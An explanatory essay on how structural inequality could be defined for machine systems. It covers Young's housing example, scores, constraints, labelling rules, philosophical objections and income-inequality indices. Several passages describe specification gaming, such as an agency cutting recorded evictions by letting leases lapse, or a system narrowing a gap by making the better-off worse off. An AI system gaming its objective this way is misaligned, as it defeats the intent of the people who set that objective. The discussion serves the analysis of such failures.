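# Defining Structural Inequality for Machines and Specifying Its Dismantling as an Objective

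## What structural inequality is and what a machine needs from a definition

Structural inequality is a lasting difference in life chances between groups or social positions that institutions and everyday practices reproduce even if no one discriminates now. Life chances include income, health, schooling and a secure home. Sociologists, economists and philosophers use the idea to explain why some gaps outlast the laws and attitudes that created them. Many of them also think such gaps are wrong and call them structural injustice, but this is a separate judgement that some people who accept the facts do not make.

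Computer systems now help decide who gets a loan, bail or scarce medical care, and researchers have trained others to set taxes in simulated economies. This has made an old question of social theory practical. Can anyone define structural inequality precisely enough for a learning system (one that adjusts itself to data) to compute it, reduce it or follow instructions about it? And if someone wanted such a system to dismantle structural inequality, what would they have to write down before anyone could recognise success?

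### Sandy's search for a flat

The best-known illustration comes from *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice* (2003), in which the political philosopher Iris Marion Young tells the story of Sandy, a white single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys Sandy's run-down building in the city to turn it into condominiums. At first she sees a chance to move closer to work, since her rent is too high and she spends more than three hours a day commuting by bus. An agent goes out of his way to help her, but most of the housing near the mall consists of family houses, the few flats there cost too much, and most of the suburban flats she can afford are on the far side of the city. So she puts some of her rent money into a car. The housing subsidy programme has a waiting time of about two years. After two months she settles for a one-bedroom flat forty-five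 minutes' drive from her job, then learns that the landlord, like most landlords there, wants three months' rent as a deposit. She has spent her savings on the car and now faces homelessness.

An unequal outcome is a difference between people, whatever its cause. Sandy travels for three hours a day, while a colleague with a house beside the mall might travel for ten minutes. Another clerk might have the same long journey as Sandy because she likes living by the sea. Discrimination occurs when a person or a rule treats someone worse because of who they are. If a landlord had turned Sandy away for having children, or a bank had refused to lend anywhere in her district (a practice called redlining), someone would be to blame, and Young did not excuse such people. But in her story, nobody turns Sandy away. Renters, buyers, lenders, developers, zoning officials and transport planners pursue ordinary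 aims, mostly lawfully, and together they produce a housing shortage that harms people in Sandy's position. Young also ruled out two other explanations. Sandy is not at fault, because she has a steady job and plays by the rules. Nor is the shortage bad luck, like a lightning strike, because anyone could have predicted that a city with a healthy market economy and no large-scale non-profit building would lack decent, cheap housing.

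The inequality is structural because it renews itself. Young used "structure" to mean the relations between social positions that shape the opportunities of the people who occupy them. She illustrates the renewal with the preference for suburbs. People move there because they expect better schools and shops. Their arrival brings better schools and shops, while the city districts they left lose residents and money and come to look like the places people feared. Demand raises suburban prices, so Sandy, who also wants to live there, is priced out by people who share her preference. Roads and rail lines then make old decisions hard to reverse for the next generation of house-hunters. An inequality can also last without being renewed this way, as when an old fortune sits in a bank account. The essay *Equality* describes structural inequalities as "the reproduced result of ongoing social relations".

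This account poses a problem for anyone who wants to give a machine orders. Young held that in most cases nobody can trace which person's action caused which part of the outcome, so there is no list of culprits to work through. *Five Faces of Oppression* (Young, 2014) adds that removing the rulers or passing some new laws would not end this kind of oppression, because major institutions systematically reproduce it. Young also acknowledged that some people might dispute her claim that Sandy's case was unjust, but she assumed it was for the rest of the lecture.

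### Four forms a definition can take

A machine-usable definition is one that a system can apply, such as a score, a constraint, a labelling rule or a written instruction. The choice among these forms may matter more than it seems to. In a 2024 essay for the AI Objectives Institute, Grietzer argued that a goal that is highly unnatural in one "specification-format" may be readily accessible in another.

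A score assigns a number S(x) to every outcome x, and the system looks for the action whose outcome scores highest. The author of a score has to settle every trade-off in advance, including trade-offs that nobody has thought of. Suppose a city gives its transport plans a higher score the smaller the difference between renters' and owners' travel times. If owners travel faster, the city can improve its score by slowing them down. Philosophers call this levelling down, because it narrows the gap by making the better-off worse off without helping anyone. An author who wants to avoid this has to add a term to S that penalizes it.

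A constraint leaves the system free to pursue something else, such as profit, so long as a chosen quantity stays within a limit: maximise P(x) subject to g(x) ≤ c. The designer has to specify only the quantity g and the limit c, not a full ranking of outcomes, but the constraint does not govern anything it leaves out. Kasirzadeh (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice*, showed this with a character much like Sandy. Mandy, a low-paid mother of two, loses her home in a city where a technology company has driven up housing costs. The company responds to public anger by offering low-interest loans, and its lending algorithm follows an "equality of opportunity" rule, a formula for treating groups of applicants alike. Mandy gets the maximum loan, but rents stay where they were and she will probably sink into debt. The system has fully met its constraint, while the process that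 led to Mandy losing her home continues. This thought experiment shows that a system can satisfy a respectable fairness constraint and leave the structure unchanged. It cannot prove that every constraint would fail in this way, and a constraint on rents might have addressed more of the structure.

A labelling rule sorts cases into those that fall under the concept and those that do not, using features that a human annotator or a classifier (a program that sorts items into categories) can check case by case. Young's account makes this difficult, because Sandy's file would contain a legal sale, an ordinary notice to leave and a standard deposit, with nothing out of order. The structural part lies in the housing market around her, so the rule has to include features of places and institutions as well as of people.

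Tang, London and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants*, wrote such a rule for variables. They wanted to pick out social determinants, conditions of a place or institution, such as school funding, that shape the outcomes of everyone in it. A variable qualifies if it meets three conditions. It describes a context that several people share. Social forces such as budgets and policies account for much of its variation from place to place. And if it is an average over the people in an area, the area's boundary does not depend on the characteristics of those people. Their worked cases come from American cities:

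| Variable | Describes a shared context? | Social forces shape it? | Boundary independent of residents' traits? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's race | No | – | – | Sensitive attribute |
| Zip code (postal area) | Yes | No | Yes | Not a social determinant |
| Racial make-up of a redlining district | Yes | Yes | No | Proxy for a sensitive attribute |
| Racial make-up of a zip code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |
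| School funding per pupil in a zip code area | Yes | Yes | Yes | Social determinant |

The variables in the third and fourth rows measure the same thing, but the rule labels them differently because the makers of the redlining maps drew their districts around the race of the residents, whereas postal boundaries follow delivery routes. A stranger could apply this rule and get the same answers. The rule only labels variables and does not measure how much inequality any of them causes.

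A written instruction is a sentence in ordinary language addressed to a language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to produce text in reply. For example, a city official might ask for changes that would reduce structural inequality in local housing. Of the four forms, this one takes the least work to write and leaves the most unspecified. The official has not said which groups to compare, over how many years, or what trade-offs would be unacceptable, and the model's training will determine those choices without any notice to the official. An instruction that specified them would start to become one of the other three forms.

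### From a broad idea to a number

All four forms presuppose that someone has already turned a loose idea into something definite. Political scientists, who have long measured ideas such as democracy, have a standard description of that process. *Measurement Validity* (Adcock and Collier, 2001) divides it into four levels, and *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge* (Wallach, Desai and colleagues, 2025) adapts the scheme for artificial intelligence.

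The top level is the background concept, the full range of meanings that people attach to a term. The second level is the systematized concept, one explicit formulation that somebody chooses for a stated purpose before measuring anything. The third is the measurement instrument, the procedure that produces the numbers, such as a classifier, annotation guidelines or a scoring formula. The bottom level is the measurements themselves.

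Wallach and colleagues worked through the case of text that demeans social groups. The background concept covers every group and every sense of "demean". To systematize it, they chose some groups (women, people over 40, people with disabilities) and some observable patterns of language, such as equating a group with an animal or a disease. The concept then becomes a count of those patterns in each output. They considered using human annotators with written guidelines as the instrument, and the resulting counts would be the measurements. They also asked whether the annotators should be sociolinguists, members of the groups, or crowdworkers, who cost less.

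For Sandy's city, the same steps might start with everything people mean by structural inequality in housing. The second step, a systematized concept, could be the difference between renters and owners in the number of jobs they can reach within forty-five minutes, to the extent that it persists for ten years under unchanged rules. The instrument would be a calculation from census and timetable data, and the measurements would be the figures for each district. Another researcher could object to any choice in the second step because each is stated explicitly.

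Wallach and colleagues found that machine-learning researchers often jump from the first level to the third. Two of their examples are StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs, widely used tests for stereotyping in language models. Both go straight from a general definition of a stereotype to crowdworkers, who have to rely on their own ideas of what counts. Some may count a factually true generalisation about a group as a stereotype and others may not, so it is hard to say what the final score measures. It is also hard to judge whether the score is any good because, as Adcock and Collier observed, checking a measure against a background concept with several competing meanings may give a different answer for each meaning. Skipping the second level also makes a measure harder for the people it affects to criticise. Someone with a disability can read a list of demeaning patterns and point out that it omits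 calling disabled people "inspirational", but few people outside the field could make the same point about a trained classifier.

Researchers use the word "structural" for different things. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) applies it to any setting where relationships among entities play a central role in shaping outcomes, which includes many networks that nobody has objected to. Amemiya, Mortenson and Heyman (2023) use it for stable, interconnected forces in society that systematically advantage some social groups over others. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) defines structural injustices as historical processes together with their negative effects today. Tang and colleagues likewise require that present practices reinforce and compound an earlier history of injustice. Young, however, counted Sandy's situation as a structural injustice because of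 her position in the housing market, without requiring a past wrong. A system that used a historical definition would have to find such a wrong first, and might well miss her.

### Specifications, proxies and contested concepts

A specification is an objective as stated to a system, which can differ from what the person stating it meant. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) explains that researchers use the term "specification gaming" when a system meets the stated objective but violates its intent. For example, a housing agency told to minimise recorded evictions could succeed by encouraging landlords to let leases run out.

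A proxy is a measurable quantity that stands in for the thing that matters. The zip code in the table above is a proxy because it correlates with school funding, air quality and the intensity of policing. It may be a good predictor of who is badly off, but it is useless as an objective because, as Tang and colleagues point out, one can improve only the conditions inside a zip code, not the zip code itself.

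Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to stop tracking what it was meant to measure once someone makes it a target. The economist Charles Goodhart's own claim was narrower. In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) quote him as saying that an observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it" for purposes of control. The glossary entry *Goodhart's Law* by Parker, Parsons and Azevedo attributes the popular wording, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", to Strathern in 1997. There are many real cases in public bodies and companies.

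A contested concept is one that people all understand but whose proper use they dispute. Gallie (1956), in *Essentially Contested Concepts*, argued that disputes over some concepts can never end, even though the parties may be arguing reasonably. He imagined a bowling championship with no points or judges, in which the title belongs to whoever plays the game best. One team's supporters prize speed, another's prize direction or spin, and each camp calls its own team the champions while knowing that the others disagree. He held that such a concept must express approval of an achievement with several parts, that people must be able to rank those parts differently, and that new circumstances must be able to change what counts as doing well. Philosophers still argue over whether any concept meets his conditions, and over whether anyone can define structural inequality. His first condition suggests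 that disputes over a definition will centre on value judgements. "Structural injustice" openly contains such a judgement, while "structural inequality" can in principle be descriptive, though choosing which gaps to describe usually involves one too.

### Three tests for a definition

A machine needs a definition that can be computed from existing data. A definition based on how much each landlord and planner contributed to Sandy's eviction would fail this test if Young was right that nobody can trace those contributions. One based on conditions in a district is more promising, because economists and sociologists already publish indices of neighbourhood deprivation. But fairness researchers usually work with data that lack the addresses needed to study neighbourhoods. Tang and colleagues report that the Adult dataset, a standard benchmark, contains no addresses, and that Folktables, a software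 package for building similar tasks from American census data, omits them from every task except one about travel time.

A machine needs a definition that still tracks the concept when a system optimises it. A measure can describe a city accurately for years and still fail this test, because describing the city puts no pressure on the measure. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) gives the failure a mathematical form. Let G be the true goal and M the proxy, and suppose a system keeps only the options whose M falls in the top share α, so that a smaller α means harder optimisation. The result depends on the error that separates M from G. As extreme errors become more common relative to extreme values of G, the correlation between M and G among the remaining options first falls towards zero, so that further effort is wasted, and then turns negative, so that further effort makes G worse. Good intentions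 don't prevent this, because the gap is a property of the proxy. If the city in Young's story maximised its number of affordable flats, it could build them all on the far side of town, where Sandy had already found some.

One test of a definition is whether people who disagree about justice can accept it for the purpose at hand. In *Mapping justice as a plural and contested concept in human-computer interaction*, Rydenfelt and Nelimarkka (2026) distinguish six conceptions of justice in Western thought: capitalist, socialist, communitarian, utilitarian, fundamental rights, and social justice. The last attends to the needs that marginalised groups voice for themselves. They imagine redesigning COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. A capitalist version would put a price on liberty, much as bail does now. A socialist version would start from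 the needs that detention interrupts, such as earning a living and keeping a home. Young's theory falls under social justice, so a designer who adopts her definition unchanged has chosen one of the six conceptions.

Agreeing on a definition for a particular purpose requires much less than agreeing about justice. The libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick held that any distribution that results from free exchange is just. A follower of his could accept that renters in Sandy's city can reach fewer jobs than owners year after year, and could accept a statistics office publishing the figure, but would object if the city then told a machine to close the gap.

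## Philosophical arguments over whether the concept can be written down

Philosophers disagree about what a social structure is and what makes one unjust, and anyone who writes a definition of structural injustice for a machine has to take a position on both questions. Sceptics deny that a pattern nobody designed can be unjust, or that anyone may use force to correct it. Critics of algorithmic fairness, the field that writes mathematical criteria for fair decisions, worry that no formula could capture the idea. One of these arguments, if sound, shows that a particular kind of definition cannot work, but most show only that anyone who writes a definition takes a side in these disputes.

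### What a structure is

The philosopher Sally Haslanger (2024), in *Social Structures as a Site for Injustice*, remarked that it is not entirely clear what social structures are. Her answer, in a chapter of Browne and McKeown's collection *What Is Structural Injustice?* (2024), begins with systems. A system is a set of particular things that stand in certain relations, such as one family, or the vehicles, tracks and signals of Boston's public transport. A structure is a network of relations that many systems can share. Different people can occupy its positions, such as parent and child, and a position affects what its occupant can do. A mother can give permission for her son's school trip by signing a form, but his friend cannot, because only a parent has that power.

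A programmer could draw this much as a graph, with positions as points and relations as the lines between them, but the rest of Haslanger's account is harder to draw. In her view, social relations arise from practices, which are learned patterns of behaviour through which people coordinate over something they value or want to avoid. Shared meanings guide a practice, and the practice seems to confirm them. People farm, sell and learn to cook whatever their culture counts as food, so the line between food and non-food comes to look natural, and an unjust arrangement can look natural for the same reason. Such arrangements also last because people who depart from a practice become hard for others to understand, some people can use the power it gives them to keep their position, and physical things, such as classroom desks bolted to the floor in rows, get in the way of change.

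A dataset would miss some of this. Haslanger's adopted daughter has a birth sister, and English has no accepted word for what that sister is to Haslanger, because American adoption practice long hid birth families. The relation exists, but an official form is unlikely to have a box for it. Mara Marin, in another chapter of *What Is Structural Injustice?*, argued that the meaning of an act also depends on who interprets it. When Rosa Parks refused to go to the back of the bus, the white majority in the South saw a violation of the rules of segregation, while another public saw a demand for equality. Nobody could choose between these interpretations using only a log of who sat where. Any computed structure is therefore likely to be incomplete, but a city can still calculate the recorded part, such as how many jobs its renters can reach.

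Maeve McKeown, who co-edited the collection, separates people from structures more sharply than Haslanger does. According to Jugov's (2025) review, also titled *What is Structural Injustice?*, McKeown holds that structures make some options harder to choose than others but do not determine what people do. McKeown also sorts structural injustices by what powerful agents could have done about them. In the pure kind, nobody intended or could foresee the harm, and nobody can remedy it. In the avoidable kind, powerful agents could foresee and prevent the harm but do not. In the deliberate kind, they keep the injustice going because they benefit from it. Young told Sandy's story as one without culprits, but McKeown would probably call it avoidable, since she argues that states could end homelessness by changing the rules of housing markets.

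A labelling rule based on McKeown's scheme would need facts about foresight, capacity and motive, none of which appear in a table of group gaps. The label could also change while the gap stayed the same, for example if a city published a reliable forecast of evictions and its officials could no longer claim that the evictions were unforeseen. Bufacchi (2024), in *Where is the injustice in structural injustice?*, objected that McKeown leaves "injustice" itself undefined, and a programmer would soon need that definition. The scheme is still useful. Nuti, in *Towards a Pluralistic Account of Structural Injustice*, warned that "structural injustice" might become an umbrella term that hides differences between injustices and between their remedies. A system that gave all three of McKeown's kinds the same label would have no basis for treating a landlords' cartel differently from an accident of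 geography.

### Status and domination

Relational egalitarians think that equality is mainly about how people stand towards one another, and that shares of goods matter largely because they affect this. In 1999 the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson imagined a State Equality Board that sends people compensation with letters pitying them for being ugly or untalented. The letters insult everyone who receives one, even though the payments make shares more equal. *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) quotes at length the legal scholar Catharine MacKinnon, who treats social hierarchy as the core problem and material deprivation as a sign and consequence of it. *The Digital Faces of Oppression and Domination* (Naudts, 2024) applies Young's version of the relational view to data-driven systems. In Young's version, oppression stops people from developing and using their abilities or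 from being heard, and domination stops them from taking part in decisions about the conditions they live under.

Suppose two tenants have the same income, the same rent and identical flats, but only one has a landlord who can evict her without giving a reason. The tenants would be equal on a score that adds up goods, but a relational egalitarian would not consider them equal, because one has to keep her landlord happy. Jugov goes further and asks whether a sexist structure would still be unjust if every man carefully avoided using his advantage and no harm were detectable. If so, a definition based on gaps in outcomes could give an unjust society a score of zero.

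This is an objection to scores that measure only what people have, not to scoring in general. A city could, for example, record how many tenants have a legal right to stay or to appeal against an eviction. Those figures would miss informal deference, such as a tenant's reluctance to complain about damp, but the city could ask tenants about that in a survey.

### The sceptics

The economist Thomas Sowell objects to inferring the cause of a gap from the gap itself. In *Discrimination and Disparities* (2018) he argued that success in most endeavours has several prerequisites and that people who lack one of them may fail altogether. If there are five prerequisites, someone with a two-thirds chance of meeting each has a (2/3)⁵, or about 13 per cent, chance of meeting them all. Someone with a one-half chance of meeting each has about a 3 per cent chance. A modest difference at each step thus produces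 a fourfold gap in the result, even if nobody is treated unfairly at the end. Sowell also noted that among American National Merit Scholarship finalists from families with five children, first-borns outnumbered all the later-borns combined, although the siblings shared parents, race and, for the most part, a home. If equal outcomes are rare even among siblings, he argued, nobody should assume that ethnic groups would have equal outcomes in the absence of injustice.

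Sowell is right that a gap alone does not reveal its cause, so structural inequality cannot be defined simply as a gap between groups. A definition that also requires institutions to reproduce the gap avoids this objection. Good schooling may be one of the five prerequisites, and if school funding depends on local property values, an institution helps determine who is likely to meet it. How much of a particular gap comes from institutions, and how much from age, geography or culture, is an empirical question.

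Friedrich Hayek, an economist and political philosopher, objected to the step from cause to injustice. In *The Mirage of Social Justice* (1976), he argued that only human conduct can be just or unjust. Prices and incomes in a market result from the choices of millions of people, each of whom knows only their own circumstances. No one decides the outcome, so it is not the kind of thing that can be unjust. On this view, Sandy has suffered a misfortune, and a government that tried to guarantee everyone their deserved share would have to direct more and more of what people do.

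Estlund (2020), in *What's Unjust About Structural Injustice?*, raised a related worry from within the field, noting that the idea has always prompted questions about how injustice relates to individual culpability. Jugov reports his view that an injustice gives people grounds for grievance only if somebody committed it. McKeown's category of avoidable structural injustice partly answers this worry. Hayek allowed that a state of affairs could be unjust if someone was responsible for causing or allowing it, and a legislature that could end a housing shortage but does not might meet that condition. He would have replied that legislatures should make general rules and not aim at particular results. His argument is strongest against pure structural injustice, where nobody could have acted differently, and philosophers have not settled whether "injustice" is the right word for such cases.

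Nozick objected that maintaining a distribution requires force. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he asked readers to start from whatever distribution they think just, then imagine that a million people each willingly pay 25 cents to watch the basketball player Wilt Chamberlain, who ends up with $250,000. To maintain the original pattern, the state must either forbid the payments or keep taking the money back. A machine instructed to hold a gap between groups below some limit would likewise have to keep interfering with voluntary exchanges for as long as the limit applied.

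But Nozick's theory also requires people to put past injustices right. He wrote that nobody could use it to condemn a particular scheme of transfer payments unless it was clear that no past injustice could justify the scheme. In a city whose government once helped to keep black families out of certain districts, that is far from clear. Some remedies also require less force than the status quo. If zoning law bans flats near Sandy's mall, repealing the ban would let owners build them. A precise descriptive definition is therefore compatible with both Nozick's objection, which restricts what a system may do about structural inequality, and Hayek's, which restricts what people should call it.

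### Formulas that stop at the decision

Kasirzadeh used the case of Mandy's loan to criticise distributive justice, the theory behind most fairness metrics, which concerns how institutions share out benefits and burdens. Kasirzadeh argued that these metrics apply the theory to the outputs of an algorithm. One requires that a given risk score mean the same for every group, and another requires that mistakes be distributed evenly. But some injustices may not be problems of distribution. Others may be, but nobody knows how to express them that way or compute the solution. Kasirzadeh concluded that distributive solutions, because they deal with outcomes, are "inherently incapable" of stopping long-lasting cycles of inequality.

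"Inherently" claims more than the argument supports, since a target can cover rents, or even seats on the planning board, as well as loans. Young resisted treating power, such as those seats, as a good to share out, because she thought this hides the fact that power is a relation between people. Kasirzadeh does not need such a strong claim. The same paper asks researchers to make the notion of structural injustice more precise, treats structural and distributive justice as complements, and suggests that algorithms might repair some structures. The argument shows that most existing metrics address distributive justice.

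Green makes a similar complaint using a distinction from legal theory. Formal equality means judging everyone by the same standard at the moment of decision. Substantive equality means considering whether a social hierarchy produced the differences between people, and whether the decision will deepen that hierarchy. Green was looking for a way around a theorem about conflicts between fairness criteria. In his best example, a program predicts perfectly which defendants will reoffend, and courts detain those it flags. The program satisfies both of the theorem's criteria. Yet past and present discrimination has left black Americans in conditions that produce more crime, so the program flags a larger share of black defendants, and the courts in effect punish people for having lived in those conditions.

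The example proves that accuracy at the point of decision is not enough for justice in Green's sense. He concludes more broadly that putting substantive equality into a mathematical model would "narrow and distort the concept". Any model narrows a concept, but distortion has to be shown case by case, and Green's own proposals are close to formulas. One of his guiding principles is to minimise the link between race and the risk of reoffending, through better schooling, welfare and housing. Another is to minimise the link between risk and punishment, for example by detaining fewer people before trial. A statistician could estimate both links and track them over time.

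These formulas would need more work as objectives for a machine. A system could weaken the link between race and risk by making life worse for white defendants, which is known as levelling down. It could also release everyone, so the objective would need some protection for victims of crime. Revising the formulas could fix both defects. Green has shown that a formula confined to one decision cannot represent what happens before and after that decision, but a formula with a wider scope might.

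### Which cases are alike

Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach (2021), in *Proceed with Caution*, start from an old principle, that procedures should treat like cases alike. Dwork and colleagues turned it into mathematics in 2012:

D(M(x), M(y)) ≤ d(x, y)

Here x and y are two people, M(x) gives the probabilities of the possible decisions about x, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The distance d(x, y) measures how much the two people differ for the purpose of the decision. The formula requires similar treatment for people who differ little, but the mathematics does not determine d.

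Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach illustrate the choice of the distance measure d with three mortgage applications that carry the same risk of default. A single mother has gaps in her employment because she had no affordable childcare. A couple comes from a formerly redlined district with poor schools and a polluting highway. The third applicant has had no such disadvantages. If d measures only credit risk, the distance between them is zero and the lender must treat them identically. If d also takes account of how they came to be risky, the lender may offer the mother and the couple better terms. Both versions of d satisfy the formula, so somebody has to choose between them on moral grounds. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach argue that only humans are capable of the deliberation this requires.

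People are responsible for the choice of d, but they can deliberate and write down their decision before the system runs. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach accept that many formal strategies are not "doomed to fail" and could be amended. When a lender cannot tell how much injustice has harmed an applicant, they even recommend a blanket rule of giving the applicant the benefit of the doubt, which a machine could follow.

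Their argument is harder to answer when it concerns things nobody thought to write down. Formerly redlined districts are hotter than others because they have more pavement and fewer trees, so a lending model might penalise their residents through average temperature, a variable few people would have suspected. Equal decisions can also have unequal effects. Zimmermann and Lee-Stronach describe two similar applicants, Ana, who is black, and Betty, who is white. The lender refuses both, but the refusal may do Ana more harm because it combines with disadvantages elsewhere in her life. These cases are good reasons to keep people reviewing the system and to measure effects as well as decisions. They show that the first version of a definition will have omissions, not that a definition is impossible. The paper limits its conclusion about what only humans can do to "the foreseeable future at least",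 and language models can already raise many of the questions it lists. Whether a lender should let a model answer them depends on who should have that authority as well as on what the model can do.

### Holding everything else fixed

A popular test for discrimination is whether the decision would have been different if the applicant had been of another race and everything else had stayed the same. Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann objected in 2020 that this question may be meaningless. Haslanger's chess example helps explain why. A rook is defined by the moves it is allowed to make. It makes no sense to ask how a game would have gone if a rook had been a bishop but kept the rook's moves, because nothing would then make it a bishop. If race is partly made up of social relations, such as where people can live and how institutions treat them, then changing someone's race while keeping all of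 those relations fixed is equally incoherent, and the same argument applies to sex.

This argument comes closest of any in this section to showing an impossibility, because its conclusion is that the quantity does not exist, not just that it is hard to calculate or that the data are poor. But it rests on a disputed view of race. Someone who thinks of race as ancestry, or as a trait that other people perceive, can still make sense of the question, and experimenters test something similar when they send employers identical applications under different names. The argument also applies only to definitions that involve imagining a person's race changed. It does not apply to a group gap, which compares averages among real people.

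*Evidence Without Injustice* proposes a test that avoids the problem by changing the unjust mechanism instead of the person's race. An analyst identifies the mechanism that makes a piece of evidence informative. If the mechanism is part of a structural injustice, the analyst asks whether the evidence would still be informative in a similar world without that mechanism. Past crime figures for a poor, segregated neighbourhood predict future crime partly because of redlining and underfunded schools, so they fail the test. Past figures for a busy railway station pass because crowds would attract pickpockets in a just society too. Failing the test is a reason for caution about using the evidence to punish people, and an extra reason to use it to help them, for example with street lighting or mediation.

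A critic could extend Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection to say that nobody can remove redlining from American history and keep the rest. *Evidence Without Injustice* replies that some mechanisms, like the optics of a camera, would work the same way with or without the injustice, and that people need only reasonable confidence about the others. This reply seems right for cameras but less certain for a century of housing policy. The test also requires the analyst to know already which mechanisms are unjust, so it can only apply an existing definition of structural injustice.

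### A definition for one purpose

All of these arguments except Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's rest on the assumption that a definition must capture everything people mean by structural injustice. Moving from a background concept to a systematized one does not require that. Branford and Kraft (2026), in *The Benchmark Trap*, use mathematical ability as an example. An engineer may want to know whether a model is accurate enough for a particular product, while a cognitive scientist may want to compare it with a human mind. Each can adopt a definition that suits their purpose without having to persuade the other.

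Haslanger's own work supports this approach. Lin and Chen (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence in a Structurally Unjust Society*, use her method of asking what people need a concept for and then defining it to serve that purpose. They define AI bias as AI systems interacting with other social factors to make existing inequalities worse. The transport department in Sandy's city could likewise adopt the renter-owner gap in reachable jobs as its definition and plan bus routes accordingly, without deciding whether anyone had wronged Sandy. A relational egalitarian could object that the gap doesn't measure landlords' power, and the department could agree and leave tenancy rights to a different measure. Sowell's readers could ask how much of the gap is due to age.

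The problem with this reply is that people tend to keep using definitions after their original purpose has passed. Branford and Kraft describe Perspective API, a tool that scores text for toxicity. Researchers built a widely used test on it, and one contestable way of measuring toxic language became the accepted standard, despite its known biases. The people who read such scores often did not choose the definition and may never see the reasons for it. Ten years after the transport department adopted its figure for planning bus routes, a court might cite that figure as proof that the city's housing is fair.

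## Formulas for inequality and fairness, and what they leave out

Economists have used standard formulas for income inequality for decades, and computer scientists have more recently written formulas for treating groups fairly. A programmer could give a machine any of these formulas today. But the usual inequality formulas produce the same number whether or not income is correlated with group membership, and the fairness formulas take as given the differences between groups that a theory of structural inequality tries to explain.

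### Three indices of income inequality

The Gini coefficient compares everyone's income with everyone else's. For N people with incomes yᵢ and a mean income of μ, it is

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |yᵢ − yⱼ| / (2N²μ)

The Gini coefficient is zero when all incomes are equal and close to one when a single person in a large population has everything. Shifa and Ranchhod (2026), in *Handbook on Inequality Measurement for Country Studies*, explain that twice the Gini multiplied by the mean gives the expected difference between the incomes of two random people. They give a Gini of about 0.70 for South Africa in 2008, so the incomes of two random South Africans would have differed, on average, by about 1.4 times the mean.

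The Theil index compares each income with the mean instead:

T = (1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ/μ) ln(yᵢ/μ)

Its values are harder to interpret, but economists like it because it divides neatly into inequality within groups and inequality between them.

The economist Anthony Atkinson proposed the third index in 1970:

A = 1 − [(1/N) Σᵢ (yᵢ/μ)^(1−ε)]^(1/(1−ε))

According to *Comparing Income Distributions* (2021), the great value of Atkinson's inequality index is that he built it on explicit value judgements, which he attributed to an imaginary independent judge. The judge names an income that, if everyone received it, would be as good for society as the actual distribution. The index is the proportion by which that income falls short of the mean income.

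The parameter ε sets how much the judge dislikes inequality, so the same incomes can give different index values. If four people have incomes of 10, 10, 30 and 30, the mean is 20. A judge with ε = 0 doesn't mind inequality and would accept 20 each as equally good, so the index is zero. At ε = 1, where the formula uses the geometric mean, the judge would accept 17.3 each, and the index is 0.13. At ε = 2, the judge would accept 15 each, and the index is 0.25.

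IPC, a poverty research centre, uses Arthur Okun's image of a leaky bucket to describe this kind of choice. A government carries money from the rich to the poor, some of it leaks out on the way, and society has to decide how much loss to tolerate. In Atkinson's formula, a little extra money for someone on 10 counts 3^ε times as much as the same money for someone on 30. Someone who sets ε at 1 therefore approves a small transfer from the richer person to the poorer one unless more than two-thirds of it leaks away. At ε = 2, the limit is eight-ninths. The usual values of ε run from 0.5 to 2, and Shifa and Ranchhod call the choice among them "somewhat arbitrary".

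The choice of inequality index can change which group looks more unequal. Shifa and Ranchhod found more inequality among black African than Indian South Africans using the Gini index (0.64 against 0.61). They found the reverse using Atkinson's index with ε = 1.5 (0.71 against 0.93), although their Indian sample was small.

The Gini also involves a value judgement, but its formula has no parameter that shows it. UN DESA, the United Nations department for economic and social affairs, points out that very different distributions can have the same Gini. Incomes of 0, 20, 20 and 20 give 0.25, and so do incomes of 10, 10, 10 and 30. Anyone who worries mainly about destitution will think the first society is much worse, because one member has no income. Atkinson's index with ε = 0.5 is also higher for the first society, at 0.25 against 0.07 for the second.

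### Who holds which income

All three indices obey the anonymity axiom, which requires an index to stay the same when people swap incomes. The axiom expresses a kind of impartiality, since a duke's poverty counts as much as a cleaner's, but it also prevents these indices from measuring structural inequality because they ignore who has which income.

Two hypothetical towns each have two residents on each bank of a river. In both towns the incomes are 10, 10, 30 and 30. In the divided town, both north bank residents have 30 and both south bank residents have 10. In the mixed town, each bank has one resident with 10 and one with 30. Both towns have a Gini coefficient of 0.25, a Theil index of about 0.131, and the same Atkinson index for any value of ε.

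Any other anonymous index would have the same problem. It would depend only on the list of incomes, which is identical in the two towns, so a machine that minimised it would rate them equally. An index of one year's incomes also can't show whether the same people stay poor. If a town's rich and poor residents swapped incomes every year, its Gini would be 0.25 each year, the same as in a town where the same two people were always poor, but everyone in the swapping town would average 20 over two years. Structural inequality is a *lasting* difference *between groups or positions*, and an anonymous index of one year's incomes leaves out both parts of that definition.

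The Theil index can recover the part about groups:

T = Σ s_g T_g + Σ s_g ln(μ_g/μ)

s_g is group g's share of all income, T_g is the Theil index inside the group and μ_g is the group's mean income. The left-hand sum is inequality within groups and the right-hand sum is inequality between them. In the divided town, everyone on the same bank has the same income, so all 0.131 of the inequality is between the banks. In the mixed town, both banks have a mean income of 20, so all 0.131 is within them. Bourguignon (1979), in *Decomposable Income Inequality Measures*, proved that Theil's is the only index that splits this way, with income shares as weights, and stays the same when all incomes double.

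But someone has to choose the groups. Suppose one man and one woman live on each bank of the divided town. Splitting its incomes by sex instead of by bank gives two groups with a mean of 20 each, and the inequality between groups disappears. Sometimes the data limit the choice. Most surveys record income by household, and analysts usually divide it equally among the members, so a husband and wife look equally well off. Shifa and Ranchhod warn that such data cannot show inequality between men and women who live together.

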